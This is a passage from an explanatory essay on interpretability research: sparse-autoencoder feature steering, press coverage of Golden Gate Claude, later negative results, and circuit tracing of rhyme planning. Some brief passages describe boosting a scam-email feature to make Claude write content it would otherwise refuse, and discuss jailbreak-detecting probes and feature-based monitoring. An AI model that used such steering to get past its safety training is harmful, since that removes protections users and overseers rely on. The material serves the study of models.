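Steering tests the name in a different way. The researchers split the activations x into the part that the SAE could rebuild, x̂, and the part that it couldn't. In the rebuilt part, they replaced the strength of the bridge feature with a fixed value s. They left everything else alone, including the unexplained part, and passed the result to the later layers. Because only one term changes, the whole procedure comes down to a single addition:

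new x = x + (s − f)d

Here f is the feature's natural strength and d is its pattern. On text unrelated to the bridge, f is usually zero, so the researchers were adding the same list of numbers to the activations at every token.

In the paper's example, s was ten times the highest value the feature had reached in the SAE's training data. When a researcher asked the altered model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found they generally had to go beyond a feature's natural range to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because related features usually rise together in ordinary text, whereas the researchers were raising only one. At a hundred times the maximum, models typically broke down, for example by repeating one token forever.

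This is causal evidence, because the researchers named the feature from the text it responded to, then raised it where it was inactive, and the model's behaviour changed in a way that matched the name. But they raised it to a strength it never reached in that text, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does when Claude is working normally. Switching features off one at a time and seeing what changes is a better guide to normal operation, and the researchers did this for a few prompts. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the most influential features included ones for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers. The researchers described this example as somewhat cherry-picked.

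The formula also shows that steering takes only one good pattern, not a catalogue of millions. An SAE isn't the only way to get that pattern. Other researchers had already steered language models by comparing activations on text with and without a concept, then adding the difference to the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues tried a quick version of this in seven cases, with only one or two examples per concept. The simpler patterns did about as well as features in two cases and failed in the other five. This favours features, but the researchers had picked the cases because feature steering had worked in them. They also warned that other methods might do as well or better with more examples, which researchers later tested.

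People had steered language models before Golden Gate Claude. The new elements were the size of the model and the use of a pattern from an SAE that nobody had trained specifically to find bridges.

### Twenty-four hours with a bridge

Anthropic launched the demonstration with a post, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), which it filed under "Product". According to the post, if users asked the chatbot how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. If they asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

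Users got what they were promised. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the model "absurdly fun and weird" after asking it to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was Golden Gate, because of the bird's striking orange colour. A recipe Willison quoted ended with instructions to pour warm chocolate over the bridge and let it dry so that pedestrians could walk across.

In the launch post, Anthropic called its method "a precise, surgical change to some of the most basic aspects" of the model's activations. The company explained that it had not asked Claude to play a part, added hidden instructions to its prompt or retrained it on new data.

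The account of the mechanism is accurate, but people using the chatbot could not confirm it, because a hidden instruction to be obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge could also produce love stories about cars in fog. The chatbot showed that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour dramatically, which any AI company can do with its own model. The paper contained the evidence that Anthropic had done so through one feature.

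The intervention can fairly be called "precise", since it changed one feature and left the others as they were, but "surgical" wrongly suggests that its effects were equally confined. The change applied at every token, whatever the subject, and made the chatbot worse at nearly everything besides talking about the bridge. Anthropic warned visitors on the chat page not to expect "reasonable" responses.

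### Is it really a Golden Gate Bridge feature?

The feature's name fits its strongest activations best. In a sample of text on which the feature was active, Claude 3 Opus rated all the strongest cases as highly consistent with the bridge. Weaker cases included text about other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments, and many of the weakest had no visible connection to the bridge.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, AIZI (2024) pointed out that the weak activations are by far the most common. Judging by eye from the paper's chart, AIZI estimated that fewer than 10% were strong enough for the name to fit. The paper's own rating for the median case was "irrelevant". AIZI compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate in extreme circumstances but uninformative the rest of the time.

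Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so a feature's name should fit those above all. They also found that rounding very weak activations to zero could make features more specific without adding much to the SAE's error. In a comment on AIZI's analysis, another SAE researcher made a similar case and proposed weighting each activation by its strength instead of counting all equally.

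Weighting activations by strength can change the result a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a feature's activations average 60% of the maximum and the other 90% average 5%. The strong activations then account for about 57% of the total strength (0.06 out of 0.105). AIZI's count and the researchers' defence can therefore both be right. But the paper doesn't give the weighted figure for the bridge feature, and the commenter conceded that removing weak activations makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

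How strongly a feature activates is also a poor guide to which features matter most. On the two prompts that Templeton and colleagues analysed most fully, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much its removal mattered was only 0.12. In the Kobe Bryant example, three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. These results are a reason to measure the effect of weak activations before dismissing them, though they don't refute the claim that a given feature matters more when it is strongly active.

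How much a feature's name matters depends on how the feature is used. The name works well for steering, because researchers set the feature's strength and can choose a level at which its meaning is clear. A monitoring system has to work with whatever strength occurs. AIZI gives the example of shutting down an AI whenever its "code error" feature is active. This would cause constant false alarms, because the feature is often weakly active on code without errors and on other text. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

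AIZI also doubted that SAEs find the same features each time. The paper lists 22 safety-related features from the smallest SAE, and AIZI could match only seven of them to features listed for the largest. A commenter objected that the lists weren't exhaustive and estimated an 80% chance of finding more matches with access to Anthropic's tools. AIZI agreed this was plausible. Seven is therefore best read as a minimum, but the paper doesn't establish how stable the features are.

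Anthropic later described the bridge feature more loosely in its information sheet for businesses, writing that the feature was active when users asked about famous bridges in San Francisco, red suspension bridges "or many similar prompts". This description is probably more accurate than "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", though less memorable.

### What the posts claimed

*Mapping the Mind* uses the phrase "first ever detailed look" twice. "First ever" is defensible when read with the rest of the sentence, which limits the claim to "a modern, production-grade large language model". In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that other researchers had already applied similar techniques to models somewhat larger than the one in its own first study. "Detailed" is harder to defend, because the team had studied one layer and believed it had found only a small fraction of that layer's features.

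The company exaggerated more clearly in the second sentence, where it announced that it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented" inside Claude. It also treated features and concepts as the same thing in its launch post for the chatbot. The researchers had found millions of features but checked the meaning of far fewer. They studied a few dozen closely, and chose the four in their main test because those four were easy to interpret. Their comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons is good evidence that features are easier to understand than neurons, but it doesn't show that each of 12 million features stands for a concept.

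Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, found the results exciting but raised a related doubt about how typical the examples were. Mowshowitz saw no claim that the researchers could pick live features at random and consistently work out what they meant.

*Mapping the Mind* also advertises Claude. Near the end, Anthropic said it was proud that Claude had "a best-in-industry safety profile and resistance to jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). The research didn't compare Claude with any competitor. If anything, it showed that anyone able to raise the right feature could get past that training, since raising a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email it would normally have refused. Anthropic did explain that ordinary users can't do this, and that people with full access to a model already had much simpler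 ways to remove its safeguards.

Anthropic described the safety features more cautiously in the post, writing that a feature for flattery means Claude could flatter people, not that it will. It listed the remaining limits near the end, including that finding all the features with current techniques would take far more computing power than training Claude did.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues also left the full discussion of limitations until near the end of their paper. The web version had no abstract, but in the introduction they cautioned readers about the safety-related features and called the research "very preliminary". A later version, which keeps the 2024 date, has an abstract that ends with the statement that "significant limitations remain".

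A reporter on deadline in 2024 therefore had to read much further to find the main limits than someone who opens that version today.

### Headlines and opening lines

Most of the reporters did find the limits. The table compares five stories, with the New York Times article as Deccan Herald reprinted it.

| Story | Headline | Features reported | Where the limits appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, in Deccan Herald | AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious | Roughly 10 million | Last four paragraphs |
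| TIME, by Perrigo | No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work. A New Discovery Could Change That | Millions | Second-to-last paragraph |
| Axios | Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain | Millions | A "Yes, but" section near the end |
| VentureBeat | Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge | Millions | Fourth paragraph |
| GZERO Media | Looking inside the black box | 10 million | Nowhere |

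The New York Times had the most restrained headline of the five. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the story with an even more cautious photo caption, in which Anthropic's researchers "claim to have found clues". Mowshowitz judged the Times article reasonably accurate but worried that it made the research seem a bigger advance than it was.

Kevin Roose's article goes beyond the evidence in its use of the word "whenever". He reported that a feature was active whenever Claude was asked to talk about San Francisco, and that others were active whenever topics such as immunology came up. That is a claim about sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues left to future work. Roose also understated the problem of cost. He wrote that finding every feature would be too expensive for all but the richest AI companies, but the researchers had concluded that the whole field needed far more efficient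 methods, because the current one would use much more computing power than training the model itself.

Perrigo got the cost right in TIME, roughly estimating it at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but described the safety experiments less reliably. According to the article, raising a feature for unsafe code made Claude write a security flaw, and suppressing it made Claude write harmless code. The paper's experiment tested only the first claim. With the feature at five times its maximum, the model wrote a short program with a memory error. The unaltered model wrote the same program correctly, so there was no unsafe code for suppression to fix. The difference matters because making a safe model misbehave tests what a feature does, while correcting an unsafe model would be a step towards a safety tool.

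Axios said in its "Yes, but" section that researchers may have to catalogue each model's features separately, a limit Anthropic hadn't mentioned in its post. Axios also warned that people could misuse the same controls to make a model more harmful. Someone who read the whole story, not just the headline, would have been well informed.

VentureBeat stated the limits earliest of the five, writing that Anthropic had made AI intelligible "to at least a very small degree". Its article also made the boldest claim, that researchers had "for the first time" glimpsed the inner workings of "the AI mind". This was false because the reporter had dropped Anthropic's qualifier about production-grade models, and the article itself goes on to describe the company's earlier look inside a smaller model. The reporter also introduced the comparison of steering to "AI mind control", though Anthropic's headline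 had already referred to a mind.

The coding method from the British health studies would miss some of these problems because it scored only the headline and first two sentences of a news story. The New York Times, TIME and VentureBeat articles all use those sentences to explain that AI systems are mysterious and don't mention the new research until later, so a coder could have scored only their headlines. The openings may still have affected how readers interpreted the news, because someone who has just learned that nobody understands these systems is likely to overrate any finding about how they work.

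Several outlets also credited Anthropic with the word "breakthrough", which was stronger than the terms it used in public. Roose wrote that the team had announced "what they called a major breakthrough", TIME reported that the company had announced a breakthrough, and GZERO Media reported that Anthropic's researchers claimed one. In the two posts, Anthropic called the work "a significant advance" and "an important milestone". The word may have come from interviews or from the separate summary Anthropic gave to reporters. The trade site AIwire called *Mapping the Mind* a press release. Its headline, *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box* (2024), was stronger than anything in the post, where Anthropic had warned that opening the box "doesn't necessarily help", because what is inside is a long list of numbers.

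Ten days after the paper came out, the chatbot was drawing most of the attention. The New York Times podcast Hard Fork invited Josh Batson, one of the paper's researchers, to discuss the chatbot. The description of the episode, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), called the experiment that made Claude keep bringing up the bridge "a major breakthrough" in understanding how large language models work. The experiment showed that raising one feature far beyond its normal range changed what Claude talked about. The case for a breakthrough depended on the millions of other features, most of which nobody had examined.

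## Were later failures reported as widely as the first findings?

On 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI announced that it had found 16 million features in GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. On 31 July, Google DeepMind published more than 30 million features from two small models that anyone can download. Over the next year, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Stanford tested how useful such features were, with mostly disappointing results.

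### The maps from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's short post *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) has a "Limitations" section, which reports that many of the features were hard to interpret and that the company had no good way to check the interpretations. It adds that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. OpenAI also found that replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction reduced the model's performance to about that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. This is more informative than the share of variance Anthropic reported, because it shows how much the part the SAE misses affects performance.

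*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that keeps a fixed number of features for each token, so it doesn't need the penalty that made Anthropic's SAEs underestimate how strongly features were active. OpenAI released SAEs for GPT-2 small, a much older model, but for GPT-4 it offered only a tool for browsing features.

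Reporters mentioned some of the findings' limits. Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* explains that finding features is only one step towards interpreting a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* describes the features as "often" understandable, a word missing from the headline. Xataka On's *OpenAI Has Just Undertaken a Challenging and Ambitious Journey* presents the 16 million features as a running total that OpenAI expected to grow.

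Snyder (2024), writing for Axios in August, correctly noted that OpenAI had examined only part of GPT-4, but misapplied one of OpenAI's comparisons. OpenAI had compared the few features that matter for any one output to the small set of concepts a person has in mind when reasoning. Snyder applied the comparison to all 16 million features.

In 2024, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of the models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Its post mentions in passing that many of the features probably overlap, but has no section on limits. DeepMind compared SAEs to a microscope and hoped they would lead to protection against deceptive AI. VentureBeat went a little further in *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*, saying the tools shed light on the models' "decision-making process", which SAEs can't do on their own. An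 AI newsletter covered the release under the title *Making LLMs Explainable*, with a subtitle about how language models "think".

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind gave away the SAEs for the models it had studied. Outside researchers could now test them without a company's help.

### Side effects of steering

Anthropic was the first to test its own features, in *Evaluating feature steering*, published on 25 October 2024. Researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. They steered each one at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests of its knowledge, biases and political opinions.

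Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. The post refers readers to the May paper for details of the method. If the units are the same, the setting of 10 at which Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge was well outside the −5 to 5 range.

Steering had side effects even inside that range. Moving a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature for immigration itself changed anti-immigration answers by only 4%. Anthropic, which in May had called steering "surgical", now warned that it might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

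Some of these surprises could be chance. The researchers looked at 29 features and 11 kinds of bias, which make more than 300 pairs. They sampled only ten answers per question, which they admit made the results noisy. The abortion feature's effect on immigration answers is harder to attribute to chance because it is so large.

The study also found that raising a feature for "multiple perspectives" lowered bias scores in all nine categories of one test without reducing accuracy. But in a small side experiment, rewording the prompt had effects about as well targeted as those of steering.

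*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar problem in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering the model to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones. The steered model did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning too, even though it never refused a test question.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues had warned that simpler steering patterns might match SAE features if researchers built them from more examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues (*AXBENCH*, 2025) tested this on 500 concepts, using the SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each concept, they assembled 72 training examples that expressed it and 72 that didn't. The simplest method, difference in means, takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

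They scored each method on two tasks. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model graded each answer as 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

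score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, but the score is zero if any grade is zero. A chatbot that ignores the question and talks about a bridge therefore scores zero, however well it describes the bridge.

| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
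| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Wu and colleagues blame part of the SAEs' poor results on the labels, which came from an automated system that tended to describe single words rather than broader ideas. Their detection results support this. When they used the training examples to choose the feature, the SAEs closed about 90% of the gap to the best method, though they still did no better than counting words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, where prompting scored more than five times as high. Both models were much smaller than commercial ones, but prompting had a bigger lead on the larger of the two, so a larger model alone seems unlikely to make SAE steering competitive.

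In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of methods for detecting prompts from users with harmful intentions. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation. A probe has so many weights that it can fit accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a classifier restricted to a few meaningful SAE features to generalise better to unfamiliar prompts.

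The classifiers were trained on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, and others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the classifiers hadn't seen.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on this test, on the same scale as the detection scores above. Classifiers based on a single SAE feature couldn't classify even the training examples properly. Classifiers using about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

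The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But an SAE may not be necessary even for this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for flaws of this kind. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they compared them with a strong enough alternative.

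Smith and colleagues announced their team was giving basic SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They based the decision on several groups' results because they didn't think their own was enough to justify it. They also said SAEs were not useless and would remain one of their tools.

Some commenters questioned whether the test was fair. Sam Marks, who had used SAEs in earlier research, argued that even with a perfect SAE, a classifier based on a few features might not hold up much better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE discards some of the information available to the probe. The test also relies on people's definition of harmful intent, and the model may organise the idea differently. This commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. One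 of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that one this large suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

The critics have a point that the test is limited, since an SAE could describe the model's concepts accurately and still make a poor detector. But for a company that wants to detect harmful requests, the linear probe is cheaper and works better.

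Research from 2026 is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Anthropic had reported a similar share of variance for Claude, and this result shows that such a figure is little evidence that the features are the right ones. However, Claude's activations may be easier to break down than artificial data.

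Peng, Movva and colleagues make the more favourable case in *Position*, arguing that SAEs are weak tools for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits most of the evidence. SAEs did badly when the DeepMind team was looking for harmful intent, but an SAE feature revealed the question marks, which the team hadn't known about.

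Google DeepMind hasn't abandoned SAEs either. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) appeared nine months after the team changed its priorities. The picture at the top of the announcement shows a chatbot that starts talking like a pirate when its "pirate" features are activated.

### News coverage of the tests

The New York Times, TIME and Axios covered the May 2024 announcement. A web search for the title of Anthropic's October study returned no results from established news outlets. A similar search for the DeepMind post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, returned forum copies, research papers and podcasts, but no news outlets. One podcast was an audio reading of the post from the forum LessWrong.

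This evidence is thin because it comes from one web search for each of the two titles, with no search of a news archive and none for coverage of AxBench. A title search would miss news stories that describe a study without naming it, as they often do, along with many paywalled articles and passing mentions in longer pieces. The searches can't rule out newspaper coverage of the setbacks, but they suggest that neither got nearly as much attention as the original announcement.

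Some press coverage did discuss the field's difficulties. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), published the month after the DeepMind post, explains, for example, that even when researchers have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, they can change the model's information about it by altering a different place. Asma Ghandeharioun, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the magazine that many things that seem as if they must be true turn out not to be.

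Among specialists, the bad news travelled well. LessWrong's editors chose the DeepMind post for wider promotion partly because it reported negative results.

### How newspapers treat refuted health findings

Studies of health news suggest that later failures are often reported less widely than first findings. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, 2012) identified the ten studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that newspapers covered most in the 1990s. Newspapers published 223 articles about those ten studies, but only 57 about 67 other studies on the same questions. Later research refuted or weakened seven of the ten findings, but only one newspaper article reported this.

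Ten studies of one condition are a small sample, so an overlapping team repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) starts with 4,723 studies linking risk factors to diseases. The team searched Factiva, a news archive, for coverage in the month after each study came out, and compared each reported finding with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

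Newspapers had covered 53 studies that were the first on their question. The meta-analyses failed to confirm 35 of these, which had been the subject of 234 newspaper articles. Newspapers covered only one of the 398 later studies that found no significant effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Three newspapers reported that study, and none mentioned that it contradicted the earlier finding, although two of them had covered that finding themselves.

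Four articles told readers that an earlier claim had failed. All four covered a 2009 meta-analysis that found no support for a famous link between a gene, stress and depression. Fifty articles had covered the original study.

Newspapers may neglect refutations because they are negative or simply because they come later. The 2017 data roughly separate these explanations, at least for risk factors that people can't change, such as genes. Newspapers covered about 23% of first studies that found an effect and none of the 154 that didn't. The paper doesn't report how many later studies found no effect. If the share was 43%, as among first studies of all kinds, newspapers covered about 1.9% of the later studies that found an effect and 0.3% of those that didn't.

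Negative results therefore do worse at both stages, but a later study is unlikely to be covered even when its results are positive. A journalist who ignores a study refuting an earlier finding would probably also have ignored one that confirmed it.

Dumas-Mallet and colleagues also found an exception for studies of things readers could change, such as smoking or eating red meat. Newspapers covered later studies of this kind almost as often as first ones (9.7% against 12.8%).

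Like a title search, their method would miss a newspaper feature that mentioned a failed finding months later. It also left out news agencies and the specialist press, where much of the reporting on AI research appears.

### Are technical setbacks just poor stories?

The innocent explanation is that few readers care about technical setbacks. A chatbot that kept bringing up a bridge was funny, and anyone could try it. The finding that a linear probe beats an SAE takes several paragraphs to explain, and someone who uses Claude to write emails has no use for it. The health research supports this explanation, since newspapers kept following a subject when readers could act on the results.

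The explanation that later results were too technical to report works less well for Anthropic's October study. The study showed that a company could shift its chatbot's answers on abortion, immigration and bias, which are often in the news, by changing a single number. A reporter could have covered that without explaining what a sparse autoencoder is.

The companies also promoted their early results more than the later setback. In May 2024, Anthropic released a public demonstration, and TIME had already interviewed its researchers by the day the paper came out. Google DeepMind launched Gemma Scope on its corporate website with an interactive demo. Its researchers reported the later setback on a forum, among results they didn't consider a good fit for a paper. A press release makes coverage more likely, so the difference in publicity probably explains part of the difference in attention. Similarly,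 the ADHD studies that made the news had appeared in more prominent journals than those that didn't.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran these tests on their own methods and published the failures in detail, which drug companies have often failed to do with disappointing trials.

The comparison with health news is also imperfect, because the later tests mostly didn't refute what the first stories had reported. Researchers did find millions of features, and raising one of them did make Claude talk about a bridge. The tests undermined the hope that features would soon be useful for controlling and monitoring AI, a goal that Anthropic had said in May 2024 still required work. A newspaper that reported the original finding accurately had nothing to correct, though readers who remembered TIME's headline, which said the discovery "could change" how little anyone knows about AI, might have wanted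 an update. Anthropic's description of steering as "surgical" held up worst, and the evidence against it came from Anthropic's own researchers.

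## Did circuit tracing let scientists read an AI's mind?

In March 2025, Anthropic announced a way to follow some of the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer. Its 2024 research had found features in Claude but not how the model uses them, which circuit tracing was meant to show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic presented the work to general readers in a post titled *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

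### How circuit tracing works

A language model such as Claude consists mainly of attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between tokens, for example from the end of one line of a poem to the start of the next. MLPs contain the neurons and process the information at each token separately.

The researchers first trained a more readable substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, it uses features to predict what an MLP will output from what goes into it, so the features can take the neurons' place in the computation. At layer ℓ, it calculates feature strengths a from the model's activations x. It then predicts the MLP's output, ŷ, from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

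a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

E and D are grids of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Training is much like an SAE's, except that the penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, which should reduce shrinkage.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues tested a transcoder on a smaller, 18-layer model. When they replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder, its most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. To avoid trivial cases, they used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

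The substitute is wrong too often to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They copy the attention patterns from the real model and add the difference between the substitute's output and the real MLPs' output as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives the same answer as Claude, so the match isn't evidence that the two reach that answer in the same way.

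Next, the researchers record which features are active on the prompt and calculate how strongly each one influences the later ones. The influence of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the first feature and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the direct paths between them. With a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5, the first feature adds 2 to the second. The resulting chart, called an attribution graph, leads from the words of the prompt to the next word the model writes.

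Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program removes the parts that matter least to the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts the method to a model that handles images, also used human experts for the final step.

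The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in Claude itself. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered Austin, and the graph included a group of Texas features. When the researchers suppressed those features and added ones for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

Some of these tests are weaker than they look because the technique holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees certain predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

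### The carrot and the rabbit

In the best-known result, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the graph back from "rabbit" to the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" were already activating features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Claude to choose words one at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end.

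When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Suppressing the rhyme feature made the line end in "jaguar", as Perrigo reported in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* for TIME. Swapping "rabbit" and "habit" for "green" had an effect only at the line break token.

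The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line by making Claude more likely to write "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the features, Claude dropped the comparison. In a test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, it continued a poem about "a bot named Claude" with "who tried to be helpful and green".

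*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning narrowly, by two conditions. Something inside the model must cause it to write a particular later word (forward planning), and the same thing must cause it to write earlier words that lead up to that one (backward planning). The carrot couplet meets both, because suppressing one group of features before the line began changed its ending and the words before it. Neither condition requires the model to be aware of a plan.

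It is much less clear how often Claude plans lines this way. In a note, Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Claude may not have planned the lines. The test on 25 poems can't settle the question because it shows only that Claude can follow a plan researchers insert, not that it would have made one itself.

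### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. They have instead looked for planning in models that anyone can download.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered the carrot prompt with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers found no feature that both represented a later word and changed the words leading up to it. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes did plan. While it was writing a comma in a sorting command, a feature was active for a "1" that came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of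 writing the comma.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and came to a very different conclusion, calling planning "universal". To steer a model from one rhyme to another, such as from "-ick" to "-ain", they applied difference in means, the simple method that Wu and colleagues had compared with SAEs, at the end of the first line. Most models switched to the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed. The researchers also removed the last word from second lines, hid the first line, and had the model fill the gap. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the preceding words had been leading to it.

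In most of these models, however, the change worked well only on the last word of the first line. Making "brick" resemble a word ending in "-ain" may only change what the model has to rhyme with, which would alter the rhyme even if the model chose it at the last moment. The missing-word test is better evidence of planning, but it doesn't show how early the planning starts, because a model that prepared the phrase "in the night" just before writing it would also pass.

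Hanna and Ameisen found roughly this kind of short-range planning in Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. In the 14-billion-parameter version, features for "accountant" helped the model write "an" rather than "a" before the word. In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the models normally rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the words the models wrote after the change led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Ameisen works at Anthropic, so the study isn't fully independent, though it found much less planning than the company had reported in Claude.

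A model can also store information about a rhyme without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest model of each family they tested. They then copied activations from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another, and counted how often the model adopted the copied rhyme. The results for four of the 14 models were:

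| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, as Claude apparently does. Ma and Rui used just five pairs of prompts, but the gap is very large, and Maar and colleagues had also found that the line break mattered in this model. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as big.

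*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) comes closer to repeating Anthropic's method because it uses cross-layer transcoders on open models. It found no readable plan at the line break, and changes there had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 lines. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had treated the fact that their changes worked only at the line break as support for planning there. In the open models, changes also worked at only one position, but that position was the same whatever pattern the researchers added, so a single sensitive position is poor evidence of a plan.

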